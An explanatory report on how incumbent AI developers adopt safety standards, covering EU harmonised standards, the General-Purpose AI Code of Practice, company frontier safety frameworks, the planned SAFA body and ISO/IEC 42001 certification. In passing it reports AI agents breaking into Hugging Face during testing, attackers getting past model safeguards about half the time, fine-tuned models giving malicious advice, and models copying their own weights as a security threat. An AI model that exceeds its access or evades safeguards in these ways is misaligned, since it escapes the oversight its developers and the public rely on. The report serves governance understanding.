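# How established AI developers adopt safety standards

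## What is an AI safety standard, and what does adopting one mean?

An AI safety standard is a written, shared set of requirements or methods that someone can use to check an AI developer's models or conduct. Safety here means "the prevention and mitigation of harms from AI", as defined in the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023). Many of the companies that now face such standards were training and selling models before the standards existed. These are incumbent developers, companies that already have AI models in use and settled ways of building, testing and releasing them. Much of the debate concerns incumbents that make frontier models, which are general-purpose models among the most capable when released.

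Engineers use the word "standard" more narrowly. Electropedia's *standard* (2013), an entry in the international electrotechnical vocabulary, defines a standard as a document that is based on consensus, approved by a recognised body and gives rules, guidelines or characteristics "for activities or their results". Standards bodies use the wider term "normative document", which also covers codes of practice and regulations, as the Croatian standards body HZN explains in *Concepts, terms, definitions*. People in AI policy tend to call all of these standards, which causes confusion because the documents differ in who writes them and in what happens to a developer that ignores them.

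### Who writes the document, and what binds the developer

A formal standard comes from a standards body and binds nobody unless a contract or law gives it force. EU law does this through harmonised standards, which the European Commission requests and then cites in the EU's Official Journal. A developer that follows one gains a presumption of conformity, meaning that authorities assume it meets the legal requirement the standard covers unless someone shows otherwise. The first harmonised standard under the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, is EN 18286:2026. It covers quality management at companies that provide "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in recruitment or credit scoring, and following it brings a presumption of conformity with Article 17 of the Act, according to Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026).

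The Commission asked for standards on high-risk systems in May 2023, and the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026. By then, the Commission had not requested standards for general-purpose models, the class that includes large language models, so no harmonised standard yet covers the duties that apply specifically to frontier models.

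Those developers instead have a code of practice, an agreed document that shows one accepted way to meet legal duties before formal standards exist. The Commission presents its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as a compliance tool comparable to harmonised standards, but the European Parliament points out that the code carries no presumption of conformity. Signing is voluntary, but a company that declines still has to meet the legal duties behind the code. Mondaq's *The EU's New AI Transparency Rules* describes a second EU code with the same structure, on marking and labelling AI-generated content.

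A voluntary commitment is a public promise that carries no legal penalty of its own if broken, and there may be no law behind it. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish protocols for evaluating and mitigating severe risks from their models, and four more joined later, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. In October 2023, the British government had taken a looser approach, setting out nine safety processes as a "potential menu" for frontier companies. It recommended no particular combination, so no company could fail to comply.

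A frontier safety framework is a developer's own published policy on how it tests for severe risks and what it does when a model reaches a threshold. The developer can rewrite it, and *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported one such revision in August 2026. A framework fits the definition of a standard poorly, since only one company uses it, but it matters here because other documents now build on it.

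Some AI safety standards are laws. California's Senate Bill 53, as quoted by METR, requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish its own framework, so the developer supplies the content. The EU's AI Act sets out the duties itself, and developers can use standards or codes to meet them. Since August 2025, providers of general-purpose models have had to keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content, and the Commission has been able to fine them since 2 August 2026, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). The Commission's AI Office sent its first binding requests for information on 29 August. Some concerned safety and security, and others went to more than 30 companies that had not published a detailed training summary. If the answers are insufficient, the office can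 evaluate a model itself, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

### What a frontier safety framework contains

Twelve companies had published frameworks by December 2025, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI. METR compared their frameworks and found nine common elements.

| Element | What it covers | Frameworks that include it (of 12) |
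|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | Abilities at which a model would pose severe risk and need new safeguards | 9 |
| Model weight security | Protection of the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, against theft | 11 |
| Deployment mitigations | Limits on access and on model behaviour to prevent misuse | 12 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | When the company will hold back a release | 9 |
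| Conditions for halting development | When it will stop building the model | 8 |
| Full capability elicitation | Testing thoroughly enough not to underestimate the model | 7 |
| Evaluation frequency | When and how often tests take place | 9 |
| Accountability | Internal and outside oversight of the policy | 12 |
| Updating the policy | How the company will revise it | 12 |

The counts record only whether a framework includes an element, and the content varies a good deal. Cohere's framework covers malware and discriminatory outputs, while Anthropic's covers weapons, cyber operations and automated AI research. xAI relies heavily on benchmark scores, whereas most of the other developers describe dangerous abilities in words.

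Safety standards usually centre on thresholds. A company works out how a model could contribute to severe harm, describes the ability that would make this possible, tests for it, and ties safeguards to the result. Under the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, for instance, OpenAI counts a model as "High" in biology and chemistry if it gives a novice with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat. OpenAI does not deploy a High model until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks, and a model at the next level, "Critical", needs safeguards even during development. The company itself judges what is sufficient. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision.

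In *Path to Astra*, on 1 September 2026, OpenAI designated its model Astra as Critical for cybersecurity, making it the company's first model to reach the upper threshold. OpenAI had concluded that Astra, with the right tools and access, could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The designation required stronger safeguards.

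### Requirements on the organisation and on the model

Some requirements concern how a company runs itself, and others concern what it builds. The EU code for general-purpose models has both, and its Commitment 8 concerns the organisation. According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), providers must assign responsibility for overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. They must also give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power, and promote a healthy risk culture. An inspector could check much of this from an organisation chart, a budget and some interviews, without running the model.

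Under Measure 4.1 of the same code, signatories define tiers of risk based on what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be beyond what the model has reached. Someone has to test the model to know which tier it has reached. But each signatory defines its own tiers, so two companies can comply with different ones.

EN 18286 is a management-system standard, which covers how an organisation sets, runs and reviews its own controls but does not specify how safe the product must be. A company can follow such a standard carefully and still make a riskier product than a competitor that follows the same one.

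Requirements also differ in how much they cover at once. An incremental requirement adds one limited duty to existing practice, with more to follow. For example, a rule might first require developers to publish a safety report with each new model, then add duties on testing and security in later years. A comprehensive requirement covers the whole process of building and releasing a model, with a set of duties that developers must meet together. Such a rule might set the same deadline for duties on testing, security, staffing, release decisions and incident reporting.

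### What a developer already has when a standard arrives

An established AI developer adopts a new standard while its work is already under way. It may have one model in training, another in trial use among its staff and several on sale, all tied to a release schedule. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI describes how it moves models through research, internal deployment and external deployment. During research, it trains and tests models in sandboxes, which are closed computing environments without live internet access. During internal deployment, its employees use the model for practical work. External deployment makes the model available to people and organisations more broadly. A model needs a safety review before each move to the next stage, and OpenAI acknowledges that its requirements slow releases. Many of these measures are recent, as the company tightened its rules after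 its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during testing in July 2026.

Developers also have their own tests and safeguards. According to OpenAI's entry in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, the company gave successive versions of GPT-4o to more than 100 outside "red teamers", people who try to make a model misbehave, before releasing it in 2024. The red teamers spoke 45 languages between them and had several months to work. Companies commonly publish findings from such tests in a system card, a safety report that accompanies the model. Developers also train models to refuse harmful requests, add filters to catch dangerous outputs, and monitor use after release, so that one safeguard may work where another fails. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report*, found that attackers with ten attempts could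 still get past the safeguards about half the time.

Customers pay for access to a particular model and build their own products on it, so when the developer alters or withdraws the model, their products change too. Developers often alter models by fine-tuning them (training them further on additional data) or connecting them to new tools. The UK government suggested in 2023 that such changes could call for a new risk assessment, and Bengio and colleagues report experimental evidence that supports this. Models that researchers fine-tuned to write insecure code also gave malicious advice on unrelated subjects. It is therefore not obvious what counts as "the model" under a standard, and there is also the question of whether models already on the market stay under the old rules (grandfathering).

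An established developer usually has a safety framework already and may keep it when the law requires another document. In 2026, OpenAI published a *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how its practices "align with emerging legal requirements" in California and the EU, but it kept its Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach. According to the *Frontier Governance Framework*, the two overlap, but the Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently and does not depend on the legal thresholds for computing power.

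### Four meanings of adoption

When a company announces that it has adopted a standard, it may mean only that it has signed a commitment or a code, and it may not have acted on it yet. Six signatories of the Seoul commitments, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, had still published no safety framework when METR compiled the December 2025 copy of its index, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

Adopting a standard may mean that the company has written a policy. A company can publish a policy before its practice matches it. When OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public document on how its models should behave, in October 2026, it said that current models did not yet fully reflect the new version, as CNA reported in *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. A policy can also predate the commitment it is meant to fulfil. In its progress report on the commitments from the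 Bletchley and Seoul summits, OpenAI (2025) pointed to its Preparedness Framework, which it had first published in December 2023, five months before Seoul. Citing an earlier policy is legitimate, but an outsider cannot tell from the document's existence whether the Seoul commitment changed anything.

A third meaning is certification, in which an outside body checks the company against a standard and issues a certificate. If the standard is a management-system standard, the certificate covers the company's procedures, not the safety of any given model.

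These three are forms of adoption on paper. A developer adopts a standard in practice when it changes how it trains, tests, secures or releases a model. OpenAI promised independent assessments of its safety controls under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement. It then signed agreements with four outside evaluators that provide for access to unfinished models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. OpenAI's practice changes once the evaluators start work inside the company. Whether their findings alter a release is a separate question, and judging how well developers generally keep their commitments takes more evidence than one case.

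A company can adopt a safety standard without changing how it works. Suppose an invented company, Harrow Lane AI, sells a chat model and updates it every six weeks. In January it signs a public commitment to test its models for severe risks. In April it publishes a framework under which it will test for help with cyberattacks before each "major release", and lets the product team decide which releases are major. In September an auditor certifies its management system after finding a named risk officer, a written test procedure and the minutes of an annual review. In November the product team gives the model the ability to browse the web and run code on customers' machines. The team classes this as a minor update and releases it on schedule without running the tests. Harrow Lane has followed its own framework and its certificate is still valid, but its engineers have worked as they did the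 year before. If the company had changed its practice, it would have run the tests in November and held the update until it had the results.

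## Who writes AI safety standards, and how does company practice become a standard?

Harrow Lane wrote its own framework, so it could comply without changing anything. How much a standard demands depends partly on who writes it, and AI safety standards come about in two main ways. In the European Union, legislators set the duties, and committees at standards bodies write the technical detail. Capability thresholds, by contrast, began in policies that developers wrote for their own use, and governments later built shared rules around them.

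### The European process

The formal process begins when the European Commission asks for a standard. On 22 May 2023, it sent such a request to CEN and CENELEC, two private organisations that bring together Europe's national standards bodies. The request covers ten areas, including risk management, human oversight, robustness, cybersecurity and quality management, according to Longterm Wiki, an online reference work. The final text of the AI Act did not appear until July 2024, so the drafters spent their first year preparing standards for a law that could still change.

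A joint committee called JTC 21 writes the drafts, with smaller working groups doing the detailed drafting. About 200 people from 22 European countries registered for its November 2025 meeting in Copenhagen, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 12* (2025). National standards bodies send most of the experts, but groups representing consumers, workers and small businesses also take part. Seventeen organisations have partner or liaison status, which lets them comment on drafts, according to Adam Leon Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*. One of them, the consumer body ANEC, says in CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) that its experts contributed to EN 18286, the quality management standard, from the beginning.

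The committee wrote a new standard to match Article 17 of the AI Act, which lists what a provider's quality management system must contain. It did so because the existing international standards left gaps. BSI's *EN 18286 and EU AI Act webinar* (2026) compares Article 17 with ISO 9001, on quality management, and ISO/IEC 42001, on the management of AI. Neither standard covers a strategy for complying with the Act, the reporting of serious incidents or communication with authorities. ISO/IEC 42001 has controls on data management, but an organisation can choose which ones to apply.

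Once a draft is ready, the national bodies open it to public comment in a stage called the public enquiry. EN 18286 was the first of the AI Act standards to reach this stage, on 30 October 2025. DIN (2026), the German standards body, published a version in German and English in February 2026 and took comments until 20 April. National bodies also vote on the draft, and larger countries' votes count for more. CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286 on 12 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026).

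A standard adopted by the standards bodies creates a presumption of conformity only after the Commission has checked that it satisfies the legal requirements it is meant to cover and cited it in the Official Journal. The Commission did this for EN 18286 through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, and the standard took legal effect on 14 October 2026, almost three years and five months after the request. If the Commission finds a standard deficient, Article 41 of the Act allows it to write its own "common specifications".

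After missing deadlines in April and August 2025, CEN and CENELEC announced an "exceptional package of measures" to make the standards available by the last quarter of 2026, in *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). They asked JTC 21 to form a small drafting group of already active experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts. At the Copenhagen meeting a month later, the Commission again stressed that the overdue standards were urgent, according to CEN-CENELEC's *The state of play on European standards supporting the AI Act*.

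When the European Parliament updated its briefing on 21 October 2026, EN 18286 was still the only standard the Commission had cited. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) lists the areas covered by the standards still in development, including risk management, cybersecurity and logging (the automatic recording of what a system does). A provider of a high-risk system could therefore gain a presumption of conformity for its quality management system, but not yet for its risk management. Legislators gave the missing standards as one reason for postponing the high-risk rules.

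EN 18286 was late, but it did not take unusually long for a European standard. Such standards take about six years on average, according to Eversheds Sutherland's *Commercially Connected Shorts* (2026), and a regulation that the Commission proposed on 6 October 2026 would reduce this to about four. Even four years is a long time for an AI developer, which may release several generations of models in that time.

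### Who takes part in the drafting

Outsiders have had trouble finding out who sits on JTC 21 because the committee shares its minutes and list of participants only among its members. The Commission cited data protection and copyright as reasons for not releasing the minutes. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, counted 143 participants and found that more than half came from companies or consultancies, 16% from universities and 9% from civil society. It put these figures to the Commission, which replied in *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025).

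An industry majority does not by itself show that companies weakened a standard. Companies employ many of the people who know how to build and test AI systems, and consultants may work for many kinds of clients. But someone reading EN 18286 cannot find out which participants supported or opposed a requirement, or whom they represented.

The group complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. In September 2025 the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry with a letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, to the Commission's president. She argued that the drafters face "not only technical but also broader discretionary choices", because they have to decide how to protect safety and fundamental rights. She also cited a 2024 ruling in which the EU's Court of Justice held that harmonised standards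 "form part of EU law", even though private organisations write them. The Commission had told the group that it was not responsible for what the standards bodies produce or how they produce it. Anjinho found this difficult to reconcile with an earlier ruling that the Commission must subject their work to "detailed monitoring".

The Commission defended its efforts to include other groups. It pays for some non-profit organisations to take part, and it considered the number of civil society experts working on the AI standards exceptionally high, while acknowledging room for improvement. In February 2026 it gave the European Ombudsman a detailed reply and let her staff inspect documents. In April, she wrote in *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* that the reply and inspection had clarified how the Commission monitors the work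 and that its officials are involved in JTC 21. The question of transparency remained unresolved. The Court had found an overriding public interest in access to finished standards but had not decided whether the same applied to agendas, minutes and lists of participants.

On 27 November 2026, European Ombudsman Anjinho asked the Commission to make the development of AI standards more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). The Ombudsman cannot compel the Commission to act. The regulation proposed in October would also increase transparency and make some standards free to read, but Parliament and the member states still have to consider it.

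### How capability thresholds became a shared rule

The capability threshold began as company policy. In late 2023, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI the first version of its Preparedness Framework, and METR an introduction to the approach. This history comes from *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks*, a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members when the report was published were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The companies had borrowed part of the idea from nuclear energy, finance and national security, which also separate manageable risks from those that require exceptional precautions.

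Most of the frameworks use two thresholds in sequence. The first is an ability that could enable extreme harm if the developer released the model without further safeguards. Meta gives the example of "PhD level proficiency in biology" in a biological weapons scenario. A model that reaches this threshold needs closer assessment and may need stronger security. The second threshold applies to the risk that remains with safeguards in place, and it determines whether the company can release the model or train it further. Amazon, for example, considers whether its safeguards would stop malicious users from reliably drawing out the dangerous ability. This sequence lets a company decide in advance how to handle an ability that no model has yet shown.

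At the Seoul summit in May 2024, governments persuaded a larger group of companies to make the same kind of promise. The companies agreed to set thresholds at which severe risks would become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. Each company still chose its own thresholds, so they adopted a common method without committing to the same level of safety.

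The next step was the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. Article 56 of the AI Act allows the Commission's AI Office to invite model providers to help draw up such a code, with support from civil society, academia and independent experts. Drafting began in September 2024 with close to 1,000 participants. Independent experts chaired the working groups, wrote the text and published three drafts for comment. Model providers also had separate workshops with the chairs. The final version came out on 10 July 2025, about two months after the date set in the Act.

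The EU's code of practice kept the threshold method from company policies, the first of which were less than two years old, and tightened it by requiring measurable tiers of risk. The AI Office can now ask developers how they set their tiers, and a signatory that ignores its tiers is not following the code it chose as its way to show compliance. California's law also builds on companies' own frameworks.

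Agreement among companies has also narrowed the risks that the frameworks cover. The Frontier Model Forum finds a growing consensus on three areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; advanced cyberattacks; and autonomous behaviour by AI systems. Each member's framework covers at least two of them. The Forum recommends such frameworks for risks that are severe, credible, possibly irreversible and greater than those from existing tools such as search engines. By those criteria, many common harms, such as biased hiring decisions, fall outside the frameworks, although companies may have other policies for them. The European standards for high-risk systems cover hiring directly.

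### Industry and government bodies in the United States

The United States has no equivalent of the European process for AI. Its main government body in this field, the Department of Commerce's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tests frontier models. The Frontier Model Forum compares its members' methods and publishes reports on them. In 2026, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic began planning a third body, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), which would set common rules for developers of the most advanced models.

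The idea came from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who in July 2026 called for an American organisation, funded mostly by industry, that would test the most powerful systems before their public release. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which US brokers regulate themselves. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working on the idea with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

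This confirmed that work was under way, but as of late September 2026 SAFA was still a plan, with a provisional name and no chief executive. On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that the companies hoped to start the body by the end of the year or early in 2027. Most of the detail comes from unnamed people who spoke to The Information, and Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, noted that her publication had not independently verified it.

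In *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese summary of the same reporting, Li Jia (2026) writes that SAFA would support third-party testing before release, write rules for reporting safety and security incidents, and accredit auditors. SAFA would also specify how developers should carry out the voluntary commitments they have already made.

The working group had not decided whether SAFA should test models itself. Some members doubted that CAISI had the resources for increasingly complex tests and wanted to supplement its testing, but nobody had settled how the two bodies would divide the work. The membership rules were also undecided. Meta and many developers of open models were not expected to be in the first round of assessments, although SAFA could include them later if their models reached its thresholds. SAFA would set those thresholds, so its founders would have a say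 in which competitors came under its rules.

SAFA lacks the government backing that FINRA has. The Securities and Exchange Commission supervises FINRA, and most US brokers have to belong to it. The three AI companies had wanted federal oversight, but a draft White House order stalled. Li reports that the heads of Meta and Nvidia had publicly opposed new controls, and that the White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government became more involved. SAFA would therefore need some other way to make a member delay a release, and Stan found that nobody had yet set out its enforcement powers.

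Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He accepts that AI needs rules, but questions who should write them, who should have a say and who stands to benefit. As a competitor, he has an interest in the answer, as do the three founders. A person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public concern by creating new organisations without solving the underlying problem.

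### What practitioners add, and what they may leave out

Developers know which tests are possible. They already test for specific abilities, whereas a legislator who copied nuclear regulation might require a numerical limit on the probability of a catastrophe. Nuclear engineers can often estimate such probabilities from the past failure rates of components, but the Frontier Model Forum points out that AI developers have little comparable history. Their estimates are mostly qualitative, and the numbers they do give often come from expert opinion, so a rule based on those numbers would look more precise than it was.

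Practitioners can also write rules quickly. Thresholds took less time to get from the first company policies into the EU code than EN 18286 took to get from request to citation, even though its subject, quality management, was much older and had international standards to draw on. This is partly because the code skipped steps such as votes by national standards bodies. But a standard that takes several generations of models to arrive may describe tests that no longer reveal much.

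Rules written by practitioners may still be hard for outsiders to check. OpenAI's phrase "sufficiently minimized" and Microsoft's reference to measures that "effectively reduce potential harms" are both open to interpretation, so two careful assessors could look at the same evidence and disagree about whether a model passed. This wording leaves a company room for judgement in unfamiliar cases, but gives an auditor few clear criteria to apply.

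Existing practice can weaken a rule through the choice of baseline. The Frontier ModelForum describes two options: a developer can measure risk against a fixed point in the past, or measure only the risk its model adds to that from models already available. If a rule of the second kind lets each new model add one percentage point to the yearly chance of a serious attack, five companies can release models in turn and all comply, yet the chance will have risen by five points. The Forum calls this "risk creep". A fixed baseline would prevent it, but a developer that used one could fall behind competitors with weaker safeguards, and the public would still face the risk from those competitors' models. The Forum regards the question as open and suggests that companies may benefit from a common approach. A common rule would solve the competitive problem only if it also applied to those competitors.

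METR's comparison of twelve frameworks provides a rough way to tell whether a rule would do more than record existing practice. A rule requiring only the elements common to all twelve, such as deployment mitigations, would not make any of the companies add a new element, although it could require better versions of existing ones and make them harder to drop. A rule requiring full capability elicitation or conditions for halting development, which several frameworks lack, would make some companies add to their frameworks, giving their representatives a reason to resist it during drafting.

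EN 18286 had a safeguard against this because Article 17 fixed the list of subjects before the committee began to write its final requirements. For example, the drafters had to include the reporting of serious incidents, even though it was missing from both of the international standards that companies already used. They could still decide how demanding each requirement would be. No legislature has given SAFA's founders such a list, so they would choose both the subjects and how demanding the requirements are.

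## What must a developer change to meet a standard?

A developer can use a gap analysis to find out what a standard would change. This compares the standard's requirements with what the developer already does. The developer first splits the text into requirements it can check one at a time. A clause on serious incidents, for example, might contain separate duties to detect them, keep records, tell an authority and meet a deadline. The developer then looks for an existing practice that addresses each requirement. The practice may go by another name, such as an engineering team's log of product faults.

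Someone then has to judge whether the practice meets the standard. A fault log may list every fault and still fall short because engineers recorded what broke but not who was harmed. Staff may also follow a good procedure for some releases and skip it for others. The company then decides how to close each gap. If the practice is sound but unwritten, the company only has to document it. Otherwise, it has to change the practice or create a new one.

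*Interplay of ISMS and AIMS in context of the EU AI Act* (2024) sorts controls in much the same way for companies with an information security management system. Some existing controls deal with AI risks, some need supplements, and new kinds of risk require new controls. According to the paper, such a company could then add an AI management system "with minimal effort". This is plausible for policies, audits and management reviews, which both systems need. But a security system does not give a company a way to test whether its model helps people build weapons.

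Developers have to keep reviewing their safety frameworks as their models change. The safety and security chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires signatories to check at least once a year whether their framework suits their current models and those they expect over the next 12 months. They must also list any times they did not follow the framework and plan remedies for any lapse that could happen again.

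### How far a requirement reaches into a release

Some gaps take much more work to close than others. A missing document usually takes the least. For example, signatories of the EU code keep a detailed description of each model's architecture for at least ten years, and engineers can write one without changing the model. A procedure demands more because it sets who must do something and when. A measurement requires computing power, skilled staff and access to a nearly finished model, so it can delay a release even if nobody acts on the result.

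A standard can set a condition for release, which requires the company to hold back any model that fails it. The most demanding requirement is a limit on risk itself, which the company can choose how to meet. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from aviation, where failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing must occur less than once per billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years of continuous flying by a single aircraft. Neither ISO/IEC 42001 nor the EU code sets such a limit for AI models.

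### ISO/IEC 42001 and its certificates

ISO/IEC (2023) wrote ISO/IEC 42001, a management-system standard, for organisations that provide or use AI. Most of its requirements concern documents and procedures. Any organisation that wants a certificate has to follow the main clauses, according to IAPP's *ISO standard offers AI Management System template*. These are clauses 4 to 10:

- **Context (4):** the organisation works out its role, for example as a producer or user of AI, and what its management system will cover.
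- **Leadership (5):** senior managers adopt an AI policy.
- **Planning (6):** the organisation assesses risks and effects on people and society, and sets objectives.
- **Support (7):** it provides staff, skills and records.
- **Operation (8):** it carries out its plans.
- **Performance evaluation (9):** it checks how well the system works.
- **Improvement (10):** it corrects failures and updates the system.

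The standard also has an annex of 38 controls on subjects such as data, transparency and relations with suppliers. A company does not have to adopt all of them, but it must justify in a "Statement of Applicability" why it included or left out each one, as Mohandas explains in a guide to the controls.

A company can set its own risk criteria and still meet the standard because the standard leaves the definition of unacceptable risk to context, contract or law, as *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026) points out. Suppose one company refuses to release any model that gives novices meaningful help with malware, while another accepts such help until it has evidence of actual attacks. If both write down their criteria, apply them, keep records and review the results, an auditor can certify both. The auditor could object if either ignored its own criteria.

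Private certification bodies carry out the audits, and a second standard, ISO/IEC 42006 (ISO/IEC, 2025), sets requirements for those bodies. Passing the audit shows that the company's procedures meet the standard but does not prove that its products are safe, legal or fair, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). *CEDAR-42001* (2026) proposes adding a separate technical diagnosis to the audit results for AI systems that control physical equipment, because ISO/IEC 42001 sets no security levels for a system's components.

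AWS (Amazon's cloud business), Google Cloud, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and IBM hold certificates, according to CEPA, a policy research centre. Companies choose which AI services to include, as BDO's *ISO 42001 and Its Impact on Customer Trust* explains, so two certificates can cover very different shares of a business. CEPA reports that the AWS, Google and Microsoft certificates cover parts of those companies' AI operations. OpenAI's *Security & privacy* describes a broader scope, covering the company's consumer and business AI products and models.

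In January 2025, Anthropic (2025) announced its certificate, issued by the audit firm Schellman. It described the certificate as independent validation of a framework that includes rigorous testing and monitoring. An auditor can confirm that a company has procedures for such testing, but customers cannot learn from the certificate what the tests found. There is also little evidence yet on how companies have adopted the standard, since accredited certification began only in 2024–2025, according to *LAAF* (2026).

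### What the EU code requires

The code's safety and security chapter has more effect on how a developer releases a model, although the European Commission notes that the chapter is relevant only to the few companies that provide the most advanced models. Before putting a model on the market, a signatory has to identify its risks, analyse them and decide whether they are acceptable. If the risks are not acceptable, the signatory has to add safeguards and repeat the assessment.

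Every signatory must cover four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of human control over a model; and harmful manipulation of people on a large scale. The Frontier Model Forum found a growing consensus among developers on areas close to the first three. A company whose framework covered only those areas would have to add manipulation, which means finding tests for it and deciding how much of that risk is acceptable.

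The company sets its own risk tiers, but it must justify them and include a safety margin. The margin must allow for tests that underestimate the model, later improvements in its abilities and people getting around its safeguards. The company may continue developing, selling or using the model only if it judges the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must take the necessary steps, which can include restricting access to the model, withholding it or recalling it.

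**Model reports.** The company explains its decision in a report to the AI Office, including why the risks are acceptable and what would make that conclusion invalid. The report also contains the test results, with at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so officials can examine some of the model's behaviour themselves. The report is due by the day of release, but the AI Office can accept it up to 15 working days late if the company is acting in good faith and has sent an interim version. The company generally has to update the report at least every six months for its most capable models.

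**Outside evaluation.** Independent evaluators must also test the model, with enough time and access to do so properly. Their access can include a version with few or no safeguards, which may reveal abilities that don't show in the public version. Samwald and colleagues say 20 working days is an appropriate minimum for most evaluations. A company can go ahead without outside evaluators if it searched early and found nobody qualified, but it must then account for the added uncertainty when judging the risks.

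**Security.** Each signatory states which attackers its security should withstand. These must include outside groups comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation, and insiders, including AI models that might copy their own weights. For unreleased models, the measures include keeping a register of every device that stores the weights and checking at least every six months who has access. A signatory can use other measures if they achieve the same objectives. A model is exempt if it is less capable than one that anybody can download.

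**Incident reporting.** The deadline for a first report depends on the harm and runs from when the company learns that its model was involved. The company has 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, and 15 for a breach of fundamental rights or serious harm to health, property or the environment. It must also report if it has reasonable grounds to suspect that its model contributed. A company that starts gathering records only after an incident could easily miss the two-day deadline.

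The code relaxes some of these duties, including outside evaluation, for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. To qualify, the new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor increases that do not materially raise the risk, and the company must not foresee any materially different way it could cause harm. The reference model can be one that was on the market before the chapter came out in July 2025, unless there are reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. An established developer can therefore compare a new model with an old one that never went through the code's full assessment.

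### How company frameworks compare with risk-management standards

Most frontier developers would begin a gap analysis with the safety framework they already have. In October 2025, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative published Ziosi and colleagues' comparison of the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta with international risk-management standards. These standards include ISO 31000, which is for organisations in general, ISO/IEC 23894, which applies ISO 31000 to AI, and ISO 14971, which is for medical devices. The comparison did not focus on ISO/IEC 42001 because that standard covers management systems, and risk management is only one part of a management system.

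The company frameworks are more specific about frontier models. They name the risks to assess and set capability thresholds, whereas the standards describe a process for finding risks and leave the organisation to apply it. Some frameworks also save effort by testing in stages. Microsoft, for example, looks for early signs of a dangerous ability and tests in depth if it finds them. The general standards rarely provide for staged or third-party testing, and ISO 31000 and ISO/IEC 23894 do not explicitly cover incident reporting. The standards also largely omit many of the safeguards AI developers use, such as filters against misuse and staged releases.

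The standards require a developer to explain why a risk is acceptable in more detail than the frameworks do. The developer has to justify its criteria, estimate the likelihood and severity of harm, and consider the limits of its knowledge. The frameworks tend to leave this reasoning implicit. A company might report that a model has crossed its biology threshold without saying how much more likely an attack has become. It may also be unclear whether the same tier means the same level of risk in biology as in cybersecurity.

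ISO 14971 requires a manufacturer that relies on the risk analysis of a similar medical device to systematically examine how the differences between the two devices could create hazards. Meta and Anthropic also compare their models with others to decide how much testing to do, but Ziosi and colleagues could not tell whether the companies examine the differences in this way. The companies may do so internally, since Ziosi and colleagues relied on what the companies had published.

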